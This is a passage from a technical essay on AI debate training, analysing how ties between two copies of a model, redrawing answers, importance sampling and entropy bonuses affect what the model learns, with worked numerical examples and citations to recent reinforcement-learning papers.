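The gradient from ties may be the larger part of the update. Suppose the judge prefers the more confident wording in 60% of ties, a margin of 0.2, and the model uses each wording half the time. If 98% of the debates are ties, the ties alone produce an expected gradient of about 0.05 towards confidence, ten times the gradient towards the right answer in the first row of the table. Because the same weights produce both the wording and the answers, a change in style might also affect which answers the model gives, in a direction unrelated to whether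 they are right.

### When the right answer loses

If the margin is negative instead, the right answer loses more debates than it wins. Then m·p(1 − p) is also negative, so disagreements make the right answer less likely. This can happen when the model has found the right answer but can't yet defend it, or when the wrong answer sounds more plausible to the judge. With a margin of −0.5, the probability of the right answer falls from 50% to 1% after about 1,000 debates.

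Recovery may be difficult. As the right answer becomes rare, the model gets less practice defending it, so the margin may stay negative. Even if the margin then rose to 0.5, the model would need about 1,200 debates to return to even odds.

A negative margin can also appear late in training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that if debaters become more capable than the judge, the training signal may invert and reinforce sophisticated errors that the judge finds plausible.

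*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier theory because a winning strategy may exist that training cannot find. In its model, one debater proposes an answer to each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and the other attacks it. Both see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. The paper proves that in some cases the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a reliable judge, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct label after each guess, k wrong labels need not cause much more than k mistakes in the long run.

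This is a worst-case result, which assumes that the wrong verdicts can fall wherever they do the most damage. Under a policy gradient, random errors on a question only reduce its margin. If the better answer would otherwise always win, a judge who errs in a quarter of the debates leaves a margin of 0.5, and training still moves in the right direction. Clustered errors are more dangerous because a judge who is right in 90% of all debates may still be wrong in most debates about one misconception, which makes the margin on that question negative.

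On such a question, ties slow the damage, because the model loses the right answer only when the copies disagree. Making the copies disagree more often speeds up learning but doesn't change the sign of m, so the model would also adopt the misconception faster.

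## Drawing a new question or drawing new answers

Shah's first and simplest remedy for ties, from Demski's 2020 thread, was to "just resample the answers / move on to a new question" if both debaters give the same answer. This is *rejection sampling*, which means drawing samples and discarding those that fail a condition, in this case that the two answers differ. The remark covers two procedures. In *moving on*, designers drop the question after a tie and take another. In *redrawing*, they keep the question and draw new pairs of answers until the two differ.

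Both methods discard tied answers before the debaters argue. In the earlier example, where a model needed about 1,200 debates to raise the probability of the right answer from 1% to 50%, it would still write about 1,200 pairs of answers but would argue only about 92 times. Training would also lose the verdicts on ties, which don't compare answers but do reward wording and give the model practice at arguing.

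Demski objected to both options. Drawing a new question leaves the model untrained on questions where the debaters agree, which worried him because agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good. He preferred drawing new answers, but thought it might take a very large number of draws, and that training might meanwhile push the model towards giving the same answer every time.

### On a single question, the two forms are the same

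Suppose the vacation question is the only one in the training set. After a tie, a designer who draws a new question gets the same one again. The tie caused no update, so the policy is unchanged and the next pair of answers comes from the same distribution as the last. The same is true for a designer who keeps the question and draws new answers. If both designers use the same random numbers, they hold the same debates in the same order and end with the same weights.

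In both cases, the probability that the next debate is between answers a and b is 2π(a)π(b)/D(q), where D(q) is the disagreement rate. When the model answers Alaska 60% of the time, Bali 30% and Hawaii 10%, two thirds of the debates are between Alaska and Bali, 22% between Alaska and Hawaii, and 11% between Bali and Hawaii. Each debate takes 1/D(q) pairs of answers on average, which is about two pairs for this policy and about 17 for the policy that gives the three answers 97%, 2% and 1% of the time.

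### How they divide training between questions

If training moves on to a new question whenever the two answers agree, every question gets the same number of attempts, and the number of debates on each is proportional to its disagreement rate. Redrawing answers to the same question until they disagree instead gives every question the same number of debates, however many attempts that takes.

Suppose a model is trained on two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. It gives the right answer to the easy question 50% of the time and to the hard question 1% of the time, so two independently drawn answers differ 50% of the time on the easy question and 1.98% of the time on the hard one. The designers update the weights only after they have a batch of 1,000 debates.

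| | Pairs drawn, easy question | Pairs drawn, hard question | Total pairs | Debates, easy question | Debates, hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on | about 1,925 | about 1,925 | about 3,850 | about 962 | about 38 |
| Redrawing | about 1,000 | about 25,250 | about 26,250 | 500 | 500 |

Redrawing produces 13 times as many debates on the hard question as moving on does, but needs about seven times as many pairs of answers overall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute an answer takes compared with a debate. If the arguments and verdict together take as much compute as 20 pairs of answers, the batch takes the equivalent of about 23,850 pairs with moving on and 46,250 with redrawing. Debating every pair, including ties, would take about 80,850 to collect the same 1,000 disagreements. Redrawing looks worse if each answer is a long proof or program, because the answers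 then take most of the compute.

Designers can also get more debates out of the answers they draw. *Learning from Self-Debate* draws eight answers to each question and then pairs two of them. Eight answers contain 28 possible pairs, whereas drawing them two at a time gives only four. Holding a debate for every pair that differs would cut the number of answers needed for 500 debates on the hard question from about 50,500 to about 7,200. The average gradient per pair would be the same, but the debates would come in clusters. A typical group with any disagreement has one right answer and seven wrong ones, so the same right answer would appear in seven debates and could lose all of them if it is badly worded.

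### What each form is really maximising

The choice between the two forms also changes the goal of training. On a two-answer question with margin m, the expected gradient per attempt is m·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. If m stays fixed, this is the slope of m·p with respect to the log-odds, so moving on to a new question raises the average probability of being right. The expected gradient per disagreement is m/2, whatever p is. This is the slope of m/2 times the log-odds, so redrawing the answers raises the average log-odds of being right.

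These goals weight the same progress differently. Improving from 1% to 2% on one question and from 50% to 51% on another each adds one percentage point. In log-odds, the improvement on the harder question is about 18 times as large.

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) find the same kind of shift when a single model trains on answers that a grader marks right or wrong. Plain policy gradients maximise the average probability of a correct answer. Sampling until a correct answer appears, then training on that answer, maximises the average logarithm of that probability. Dividing each question's gradient by the variance of its rewards gives a goal close to the log-odds. Redrawing in a debate has nearly the same effect as this division, because D(q) on a two-answer question is twice the variance of a right-or-wrong score.

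Davis and Recht point out that for a single question all these goals are equivalent, because anything that increases the probability also increases its logarithm and its log-odds. For several questions, they say the practical effect of choosing one goal over another is hard to predict. A model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly would have the same ideal end point under any of the goals. The choice matters when training stops early, or when improving on one question makes the model worse on another. They see no general reason to prefer any of the rescaled goals to the plain probability, so the extra weight that redrawing gives to one-sided questions is not necessarily an advantage.

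### Questions the model already knows

Easy questions get that extra attention too. A model that is right 99% of the time disagrees with its copy as rarely as one that is right 1% of the time, so redrawing takes 50 pairs per debate in both cases.

Trainers who have an answer key can avoid this. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps sampling on a question until the model has produced enough correct answers, so the questions it usually gets wrong receive more samples. Debate is for questions without an answer key. Its designers can count how many pairs a question needed before the copies disagreed, but that count estimates D(q), not p.

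Redrawing also takes more computing as the model improves. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and each disagreement moves the log-odds by 0.1, as before. Raising the probability of the right answer from 99% to 99.9% takes about 46 debates and roughly 8,000 pairs of answers. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes another 46 debates and about ten times as many pairs. If every question had to receive its share of debates, nearly all the computing would eventually go to questions the model already answers correctly almost every time.

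Designers could redraw up to 50 times and then move on to a new question. In the example above, the easy question would almost always produce a debate, and the hard question would produce one on 63% of visits. If the right answer had a probability of one in a million, only about one visit in 10,000 would produce a debate. A limited redraw therefore works like unlimited redrawing when questions are moderately one-sided, and like moving on when the copies almost never disagree. Davis and Recht analyse a similar limit in single-model training, where the algorithm draws a fixed number of answers, trains on the correct ones and skips the question if none are correct. With one draw, this training maximises the probability of a correct answer. As the number of draws grows, the objective approaches the logarithm of that probability.

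Another compromise, which Xiong and colleagues test, is to allocate samples in proportion to 1/√p rather than 1/p and correct for the rest by giving the harder questions' gradients more weight. The equivalent for debate would be to draw pairs in proportion to 1/√D(q). For the two questions above, a batch of 1,000 debates would then take about 10,050 pairs and include about 166 debates on the hard question. This requires a running estimate of each question's disagreement rate, which the designers can get by counting ties.

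### When more disagreements make matters worse

Every debate after a redraw compares two different answers, but both may be wrong, and a right answer may still lose. So Demski's three reasons why variety might disappear too early (rare right answers, worse alternatives and weak defence) still matter after ties are discarded.

Rarity alone only increases the number of answers that must be drawn, but that number can be prohibitive. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, a single disagreement takes about 500,000 pairs, or a million answers. With a margin of 0.5, the right answer still has a one-in-four chance of losing that debate. Reaching even odds would take only about 276 debates, but getting those debates would take about 11 million pairs for one question.

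The second reason applies only when there are at least three answers. The model in the earlier example answers Alaska 90% of the time, Antarctica 9% and Bali 1%, where Bali is best, Antarctica is worst and the better answer always wins. Ties make up 82% of the pairs. Of the remaining debates, 89% are between Alaska and Antarctica, and each of these slightly lowers Bali's probability. Redrawing answers divides the expected gradient on the question by D(q) but leaves its direction unchanged, so Bali's average loss rises from about 0.009 percentage points per pair to about 0.05 per debate.

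In this example, the model recovers. Each debate reduces the ratio of Antarctica to Bali by about 10%, and Bali starts to gain on average once Antarctica is no more than about twice as likely. Reaching that point takes about 15 debates and 220 pairs, during which Bali falls from 1% to about 0.6%. Redrawing takes about 15 visits to the question to get there, with one debate on each, while moving on takes about 220.

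Suppose instead that Bali starts at one in a million, so that two of Demski's reasons apply at once. The turning point then comes after about 107 debates, nearly all of them between Alaska and Antarctica. By then, Bali's probability has fallen about ten-thousandfold, too low for any practical number of draws to find it. This calculation adjusts each answer's logit separately. In a real network, training on other questions also affects the answer to this one, which may keep Bali's probability from falling this far or make it fall sooner.

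Demski's third reason corresponds to a negative margin, where the right answer loses more debates than it wins. Redrawing then trains the model out of giving the right answer in fewer visits to the question, because each visit produces a debate. But those debates are also the model's only direct practice at defending the right answer against the wrong one, and on the hard question in the table redrawing provides 500 of them rather than 38. Redrawing helps if the model learns to defend the right answer before it stops giving it. We can't work this out from the arithmetic, because it depends on how quickly a particular model learns to argue.

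### Noise that training removes

If two copies of one network are too alike, designers might try to make them differ, for instance by giving each debater its own random number in the prompt. Demski worries that the network would learn to ignore this noise, as a simple example illustrates.

Suppose each debater privately sees the result of its own coin toss. After heads, the model recommends Alaska 90% of the time and otherwise Bali. After tails, the percentages are reversed. Overall, each answer has a probability of 50% and the debaters disagree half the time, compared with 18% if both always saw heads. But if Bali wins more often than it loses, recommending it earns a higher average reward after either result. Training then raises Bali's probability in both cases until the coin no longer affects the answer.

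Here this is harmless, because the noise disappears as the model learns the better answer. It becomes a problem if Hawaii is better than both and neither result of the coin leads to it. The copies will then differ only until the model learns to choose Bali over Alaska, after which both will answer Bali. A consistent preference for one of the answers the noise produces is what removes the noise. Ties don't remove it, because they don't change the answers, and if Alaska and Bali were equally good, verdicts wouldn't remove it on average either.

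Randomness outside the network is only a little safer. Language models have a *temperature* setting, which divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random. Training can't change the setting, but it can cancel the effect by making the logits larger. If training doubles the logits, the model gives the same probabilities at a temperature of 2 as it gave before at a temperature of 1.

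### Redrawing only one of the answers

After a tie, a designer could keep Alice's answer and redraw only Bob's until it differs, instead of discarding both. On a question with two possible answers, this saves exactly one answer per debate on average. If each draw has a 1% chance of giving the right answer, a debate takes about 100 answers instead of 101.

This tiny saving can create a serious bias in Alice's favour. When designers redraw both answers, either debater is equally likely to get the rarer one. If they keep Alice's answer and redraw only Bob's, hers is an ordinary draw from the policy, so on this question she has the common answer in 99% of debates and Bob has the rare one. A judge who notices the pattern can tell, before reading any arguments, which answer the model usually gives. If the model is usually right across the training questions, the judge has a reason to favour Alice,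 which recreates the problem of the trusted first speaker from the turn-taking game. The bias would work against rare right answers, the ones redrawing is supposed to help.

Shuffling the debaters' positions in the transcript removes the clue. *Learning from Self-Debate* does something similar in one of its methods, where the model reads the most common and second most common of the eight answers in random order and then writes a new answer. The most common answer is more likely to be correct, so a model that always saw it in the same place could learn to pick that place without examining the reasoning.

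Shuffling can't prevent the debaters from raising the subject themselves. Demski considered a turn-taking debate in which the judge isn't told which debater answered first, and worried that one debater might argue that the other's answer looked chosen to be close to its own. The debater might even be able to prove this if the debaters are allowed to inspect each other's internal activations. After a one-sided redraw, Alice could similarly argue that the model hardly ever gives Bob's answer. She could also argue this after both answers were redrawn, whenever hers happened to be the common one, so the judge's instructions would have to rule it out as evidence.

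With three or more answers, keeping one debater's answer and redrawing the other's also changes which comparisons the judge sees. For the policy of 60% Alaska, 30% Bali and 10% Hawaii, the share of debates between Bali and Hawaii falls from 11% to 8%. For the policy of 97%, 2% and 1%, it falls from 0.7% to 0.04%. If the usual answer is wrong in this second case, the designers lose nearly all their direct evidence about which of the less common answers is best.

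Pairing the two most common answers goes further in this direction. It guarantees a disagreement, but when the policy is Alaska 90%, Antarctica 9% and Bali 1%, it will rarely select Bali. Even so, it did well in *Learning from Self-Debate*, which compared it with random pairing, where some pairs agreed. After training, five copies of the model answered mathematics problems and revised their answers once after reading each other's. Their average accuracy on four benchmarks was 35.8% with both methods for the smallest model, 57.7% with the most common answers against 55.6% with random pairs for the middle one, and 61.6% against 60.0% for the largest. This training used known correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts, and the two methods differ in more than whether they allow ties, so the results only indirectly support discarding ties in debate.

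| Procedure after a tie | What it saves | What it spends | What it biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on to a new question | Arguments and verdicts on ties, and repeated draws on one-sided questions | One pair of answers per attempt | Favours questions on which the copies already disagree |
| Redraw both answers without a limit | Arguments and verdicts on ties | 1/D(q) pairs per debate, without bound as agreement becomes complete | Gives more weight to one-sided questions, whether the usual answer is right or wrong |
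| Redraw both answers up to a limit | Arguments and verdicts on ties, and the longest searches | At most the limit on each visit | Still neglects questions on which the copies almost never disagree |
| Redraw one answer | One more answer per debate, if there are two possible answers | Almost as much as redrawing both | Gives the redrawn debater the rarer answer, and reduces comparisons between uncommon answers |

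### Deciding whether two answers are the same

All these procedures need a test for ties. In mathematics, a program can compare the final numbers. For prose answers, Shah suggested that a human or a model could decide whether they are the same. A human would have to read every pair, including the 25,250 on the hard question, so in practice the grader would nearly always be a model, and it would make mistakes.

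The grader may mistake two versions of the same answer for different answers. "Bali" and "Definitely Bali" then go to a full debate, and the verdict trains the model's style. These mistakes make up a larger share of debates as real disagreements become rarer. Suppose the grader passes 1% of ties as disagreements and never makes the opposite mistake. About 1% of the debates on the easy question are then really ties, compared with a third on the hard question and more than 99.9% when the right answer has a probability of one in a million.

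In that last case, the grader's mistakes also hide the problem. Finding a disagreement should take about 500,000 pairs, but the grader's mistakes produce a false one after about 100. The designers would see a question that produced debates after a reasonable number of pairs, while the model learned almost nothing about which answer was better.

The opposite mistake is to treat different answers as the same. If this happens at random, it only adds draws, on average about 11% more per debate when the grader misses 10% of real disagreements. A consistent mistake is much worse. Suppose one debater recommends Bali now and the other recommends Bali in July, and the better choice depends on the season. A grader that compares only the destinations will discard this pair however many times the designers redraw, so the model can never learn the better answer from a debate. This mistake is especially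 likely when a correct answer differs from a common misconception only in a detail.

The designers therefore have to choose which mistake they would rather the grader make, and the better choice depends on how often the copies disagree. A grader that readily marks answers as different wastes few debates when the copies often disagree, but it fills the batch with false disagreements when they nearly always agree. A second check helps in that case and takes little extra compute, because only the few pairs that pass the first check need it. If each check independently passed 1% of ties, adding the second would reduce the share of false disagreements on the hard question from a third to about 0.5%. Two checks by the same model would probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

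Even a perfect test of whether two answers are the same would not be enough, because different answers don't always conflict. Demski, explaining a point by Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, listed three separate problems: telling whether two claims are different, telling whether they exclude each other, and comparing their quality when they use very different concepts. An engineer and an economist might both answer a question about large-scale irrigation well, the engineer in terms of fluid mechanics and the economist in terms of public funding. Shah agreed that such comparisons aren't easy, but thought they were meaningfully easier when both debaters answered the same question.

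Elasky and Nakasako found many such pairs when they ran debates between language models that could choose their own answers. When GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, debated a set of programming tasks, both solutions were correct in 82% of rounds. Comparing the programs' text would show a difference in almost every round, yet at most 18% of rounds could have had one right and one wrong solution. For a weaker model on a set of visual puzzles, both answers were correct in only 6% of rounds, so both could have been wrong in many of the others. Elasky and Nakasako let the judge declare that both debaters had won or both had lost. If both programs were correct, a judge who had to pick a winner would reward one and penalise the other.

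For programs, a better test is to run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Designers don't need to know the correct output, and the test groups together all programs that behave alike, however different their code. It can miss a difference that appears only on inputs nobody tried.

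## Importance sampling and the entropy bonus

Redrawing answers wastes most of them, because designers have to wait for the policy to produce a disagreement by chance. Shah's other two suggestions in the 2020 thread, importance sampling and an entropy bonus, would shorten the wait.

### Choosing a disagreement and correcting for the choice

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. If an output has probability π under the distribution of interest and μ under the sampling distribution, its result is weighted by π/μ, so outputs that are more likely under μ than under π count for less. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the method for language models, where it usually corrects for small differences between the model that generated the outputs and the model being trained.

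In a debate, the sample is a pair of answers (a, b). Designers draw it from a distribution μ(a, b) in which the answers always differ, hold the debate, and multiply the update by π(a)π(b)/μ(a, b). This gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average equals the true expected gradient, as long as μ can produce every pair of different answers that the policy π can. Leaving out identical pairs does no harm because they add nothing to the gradient.

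Suppose the model gives the right answer 1% of the time on the question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose also that μ assigns the right answer to Alice and the wrong one to Bob in half of the debates, and the reverse in the other half. Each arrangement has probability 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 under the policy and 0.5 under μ, so the weight is 0.0198, which equals the disagreement rate under the policy. With a margin of 0.5, the expected gradient for one debater when the answers differ is 0.25. Multiplying this by the weight gives about 0.005, the same small expected gradient as ordinary sampling.

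The method therefore removes the search for disagreements but leaves the gradient small. Redrawing took about 25,250 pairs to obtain 500 debates on this question, while sampling from μ takes only 500. The method also removes most of the noise in the gradient estimate. Ordinary sampling changes the log-odds by 0.1 in 2% of pairs and not at all in the rest, whereas the weighted method changes them by 0.002 every time. The average change is the same, but the weighted method's variance is about 67 times smaller, so 15 weighted debates estimate the gradient as precisely as 1,000 ordinary pairs.

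Training still moves slowly if the step size stays at 0.1:

| Method | Average rise in log-odds per debate at the start | Debates needed to go from 1% to 50% | What training maximises over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate every ordinary pair | 0.001 | about 1,200 | Average probability of being right |
| Importance sampling with weights | 0.001 | about 1,100 | Average probability of being right |
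| Importance sampling without weights | 0.05 | about 92 | Average log-odds of being right |

Because the estimate is less noisy, designers could use a larger step. Restoring the full update on this question would require a step 50 times larger, but that step would also apply to an easy question where the copies disagree half the time. The weight on the easy question is 0.5, so a single verdict would move the log-odds by 2.5.

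Dropping the weights restores the full update on every question. On a two-answer question this has the same effect as redrawing, including the change of goal from probability to log-odds, but no answers are discarded. Dividing each weight by the average weight for the same question has the same effect as dropping the weights. If the average is instead taken over a batch split evenly between the easy question and the hard one, the weights become about 1.9 for the easy question and 0.08 for the hard one. The hard question still receives much smaller updates, so normalising over the batch only increases the step size.

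With three or more answers, dropping the weights can also change the direction of training. In the earlier example with Alaska at 90%, Antarctica at 9% and Bali at 1%, redrawing lowered Bali's probability by about 0.05 percentage points per debate. If μ picks each of the three pairings equally often and designers drop the weights, Bali's probability instead rises by about 0.07 points per debate.

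Training without the weights can also go wrong. Suppose Alaska always beats Antarctica, while Bali beats Alaska in 55% of debates and Antarctica in 60%. Bali wins most of its debates against each rival, but Alaska has the better overall record. With equal pairings and no weights, the average debate raises Alaska's logit by 0.03 and Bali's by only 0.01, so Alaska becomes the dominant answer. The weights would prevent this. As Antarctica became rare, Alaska's wins against it would count for less, and Bali would eventually overtake Alaska.

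### Whether anyone can compute the weights

Shah said his suggestion works "as long as you can evaluate the original probability of any given answer". This is easy for a model that picks from a short list. But a language model can word the same answer in many ways, and a reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, a long working-out that the judge may never see. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) writes the probability of an answer as a sum over all possible chains of thought, which are too numerous to enumerate.

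Designers could estimate the sum by sampling chains and averaging the answer's probability after each one. But if a chain nearly always settles the answer, estimating a probability of 1% to within about a tenth of its value takes around 9,900 chains, while redrawing finds a disagreement after about 101 answers. The estimate would require far more sampling than the search it was supposed to replace, unless designers could reuse it for many debates.

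Dropping the weights does not avoid the difficulty if the answer comes from outside the model, because the update then needs the gradient of log π(a). *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that samples can't give an unbiased estimate of this gradient when π(a) is a sum over chains, and optimises a lower bound instead. The weighted update does not have this problem, because π(a)∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a), which samples can estimate without bias.

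A more practical approach is to weight the complete text, including the chain of thought and the exact wording. The weight is then the ratio of that text's probabilities under the two distributions, so the total probability of the answer isn't needed. As Han and Hu explain, a model can score a finished text in one pass, which is much faster than generating it. But μ must then be a model that assigns probabilities to complete texts, so a handwritten list of answers isn't enough. If the policy spreads Bali's 1% evenly over 100 wordings and the list contains only one of them, the weighted estimate misses at least 99% of Bali's contribution.

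A different problem with complete texts is that their weights vary enormously. The weight of a text is the product of the ratios for its *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) shows that if the logarithm of every ratio lies between −L and L, the weight of a text of T tokens lies between e^(−LT) and e^(LT). If L is 0.01, the probabilities that the two distributions give any token differ by at most about 1%. A 20-token answer then has a weight between 0.82 and 1.22, but a 1,000-token chain of thought could have a weight between 1/22,000 and 22,000. According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance grows exponentially with length. A few texts with huge weights then dominate the batch.

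These figures are for a sampler that nearly matches the model. In debate, μ has to differ from the policy, since its purpose is to produce answers the policy rarely gives.

Designers can reduce the variance of the importance weights by sampling only the opening answer from μ. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the weight of a whole text has a higher variance than the weight of its opening part, if the two distributions can still differ after that point. When the current model writes all the arguments, their ratios are 1 and add no variance. This works well for a debater that states its answer immediately, but a reasoning model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the weight has to include the chain of thought too.

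Researchers who train language models usually accept some bias in return for steadier weights. GSPO, for example, replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean. *VESPO* criticises this because texts of different lengths can then receive the same weight when their true weights differ. In a debate, using the geometric mean would almost eliminate the correction. A pair of answers with 100 tokens in total and a true weight of 0.0198 would receive a weight of 0.96. Another common method weights each token separately. Han and Hu show that this optimises a different objective, which approximates the real one only when the model is close to the sampler.

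Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested training without the correction. They trained a small language model to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and updated it twice on each batch of outputs. Removing the importance weights had almost no effect on stability, although it biases the gradient. This suggests that the weights matter little for stability when the sampler is at most one update behind the model, but the result doesn't extend to a sampler that gives the right answer 50 times as often as the model does.

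In the same experiment, training became unstable when Zhang and colleagues removed *clipping*, a rule that discards an update if the model's probability for an output already differs too much from the sampler's and the update would widen the gap. Clipping is standard in language-model training, but it would work badly if μ were deliberately different from the policy. In the two-answer example, the policy gives the right answer 1% of the time and μ gives it 50% of the time. Clipping would keep the updates when this rare answer wins, because they bring the model closer to μ, and discard them when the common answer wins. The rare answer would become more likely until the model roughly matched μ, even if that answer were wrong and lost most of its debates.

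### A sampler has to find good answers first

This assumes that μ can produce the right answer. It could in the two-answer example, which listed both answers in advance. On an open question, designers need a way to find good answers that the policy rarely gives.

The simplest sampler is the model itself at a higher temperature. For a single choice between two answers, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds. A right answer with a probability of one in a million then appears about once in 1,000 draws, and getting one disagreement requires about 500 pairs instead of 500,000. The probabilities are also easy to compute. Over a long chain of thought, though, this temperature adds randomness to every word, so most of the resulting texts would be poor.

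Another model could supply the variety. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) has small auxiliary models write solutions, and the main model continues from the opening part of each. The opening ends just before the main model's uncertainty drops most sharply, because by the time of that drop the main model has adapted to the borrowed reasoning. This method doesn't need a known answer, so designers could use it in debate. It makes the model try unfamiliar approaches, though these aren't necessarily better.

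Guidance works better when it comes from someone who knows the solution. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a model the first part of a human-written or other trusted solution to a hard problem, told it to build on this, and trained it on its own continuations. What the model learned carried over to the same problems without the help, and it solved 10% more of a hard training set when it had 16 attempts per problem. Because the model wrote the continuations itself, the method did not need importance weights to correct for training on someone else's text. But designers use debate on questions for which they have no trusted solution.

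Some methods train a second distribution to write chains of thought that lead to a given answer, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) does with correct answers. In a debate, designers could request reasoning for any answer they wanted to test, right or wrong, but someone would still have to propose the answer. Davis and Recht state that in single-model training, no refinement of the policy gradient will help if neither the model nor the engineer can generate correct answers.

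### Rewarding varied answers

The *entropy* of a policy measures how widely it spreads its probability. For answers to one question, it is −Σπ(a) log π(a), which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. An *entropy bonus* adds this quantity, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the reward.

In the two-answer example, let x be the log-odds of the right answer. The debate contributes m·p(1 − p) to the expected gradient, as before, and the bonus contributes −βx·p(1 − p). Together they give

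p(1 − p)(m − βx),

which is zero when x = m/β. The same result follows from a general formula in GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Under an entropy bonus, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities settles at the difference between their rewards divided by β. In a debate the right answer earns (1 − p)m on average and the wrong one earns −pm, so the difference is always m.

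| β | Right answer settles at, if m = 0.5 | Right answer settles at, if m = −0.5 | Disagreement rate in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.009% |

With β at 0.1, the entropy bonus reduces accuracy only slightly when the right answer wins 75% of its debates, but two copies will again agree nearly all the time. The bonus matters more when the right answer usually loses, because it stops that answer's probability from falling below 0.7% towards zero. About one pair in 75 then still disagrees. If the model later learns to defend the right answer and the margin becomes positive, the answer is still common enough to recover. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar property for another adversarial game, in which an entropy bonus keeps the probability of every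 possible answer above zero.

The bonus is much better at preserving variety than at restoring it, because its gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p). When the right answer has a probability of 1%, a bonus with β = 0.1 nearly doubles the expected gradient, from 0.005 to 0.0095. When the probability is one in a million, the bonus contributes nearly three times as much to the gradient as the verdicts do, but the total is only about 0.000002. A model that starts training with nearly all its probability on one answer to each question will therefore stay that way for a long time.

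### Phasing the bonus out

Shah wanted the bonus to fade, so that the final model would not keep giving wrong answers for the sake of variety. *Yahtzee* (2026), which trains a program to play the dice game, follows a typical schedule, holding the bonus constant at first and then reducing it linearly to a final value near the end of training. It also uses separate bonuses for rolling and scoring, because the rolling decisions tended to lose variety early. A debate could similarly have one bonus for answers and another for arguments.

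If the right answer has a positive margin by the time the bonus fades, the schedule works as Shah intended. If the margin is still negative, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the right answer's probability from 0.7% to 0.005%, and further reductions soon make it unreachable. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly finds that, as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs a related penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Designers without an answer key can't tell from the disagreement rate when it is safe to reduce β, because the rate is the same for margins of 0.5 and −0.5.

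A constant β isn't reliable either. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) describes a run in which entropy was steady early in training and then fluctuated sharply after step 200, even though the bonus coefficient stayed the same. Shen instead adjusts β automatically to keep entropy within a chosen range. Designers of a debate could control the disagreement rate in the same way, but this would lower accuracy on questions the model knows. On a two-answer question, keeping disagreement at 10% limits the model's accuracy to at most 94.7%.

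### Too many answers and too many wordings

An entropy bonus takes more probability away from the right answer when there are many possible answers. Suppose one right answer beats each of 1,000 wrong ones with a margin of 0.5, and the wrong ones are evenly matched. With β at 0.1, the right answer settles at about 148 times the probability of any single wrong answer. That ratio would give it 99.3% of the probability if there were only one wrong answer, but with 1,000 it gets only about 13%.

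Shen argues that this is why entropy bonuses have helped much less in language models than in robotics and games. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and few of the possible texts are good. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, a bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when fewer than five were. Shen therefore applies the bonus only to tokens that the model already considers likely. This reduces the harm from the bonus, but a rare right answer may begin with one of the excluded tokens.

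Most of the variety that a bonus produces may also be irrelevant to the debate. The entropy of a text equals the entropy of its answer plus the average entropy of the wording given that answer. Splitting evenly between two answers adds 0.69 nats, whereas choosing evenly among 1,000 wordings of one answer adds 6.9. A model can therefore earn a large bonus by recommending Alaska in a thousand different ways, even though its copies will always tie because they give the same answer.

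The bonus can also favour an answer because there are more ways to say it. If the model has 1,000 acceptable wordings for Alaska and ten for Bali, equal rewards would lead it to recommend Alaska about 99% of the time. If Bali is right and has a margin of 0.5, then with β at 0.1 the model would settle on recommending Bali about 60% of the time, compared with 99.3% if both answers had the same number of wordings. This puts precise answers at a disadvantage, because they usually allow fewer wordings than vague ones.

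*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports a related problem inside chains of thought. Most tokens are nearly certain because fluent language requires them, and a bonus that makes all tokens more random can damage the reasoning. Performance improved when entropy was increased only at the minority of tokens where the model was already uncertain. Such a token might mark a real choice between answers, or only between two synonyms.

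The bonus would fit debate better if it applied to the meaning of the answer. Designers could group sampled answers by meaning, using the same grader that detects ties, and reward entropy across the groups. A simpler version, closer to Shah's description, gives both debaters a fixed reward c whenever their answers differ. But the effect of this reward is capped, so it can't protect every rare answer. In the two-answer example, it favours the right answer by c(1 − 2p), which is at most c. If the margin m is −0.5, a reward of 0.5 or less can't stop the right answer from disappearing. A reward of 1 would hold it at 25%, but would also hold a right answer with a margin of +0.5 at only 75%.

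A third possibility is to divide each answer's reward by the policy's probability of giving it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy trained this way gives answers in proportion to their rewards, so it stays varied without an entropy bonus. If the reward were the chance of winning a debate and the margin were 0.5, the policy would settle on giving the right answer only about 63% of the time. The method also needs the probability of each answer, which designers of a reasoning model can't compute.

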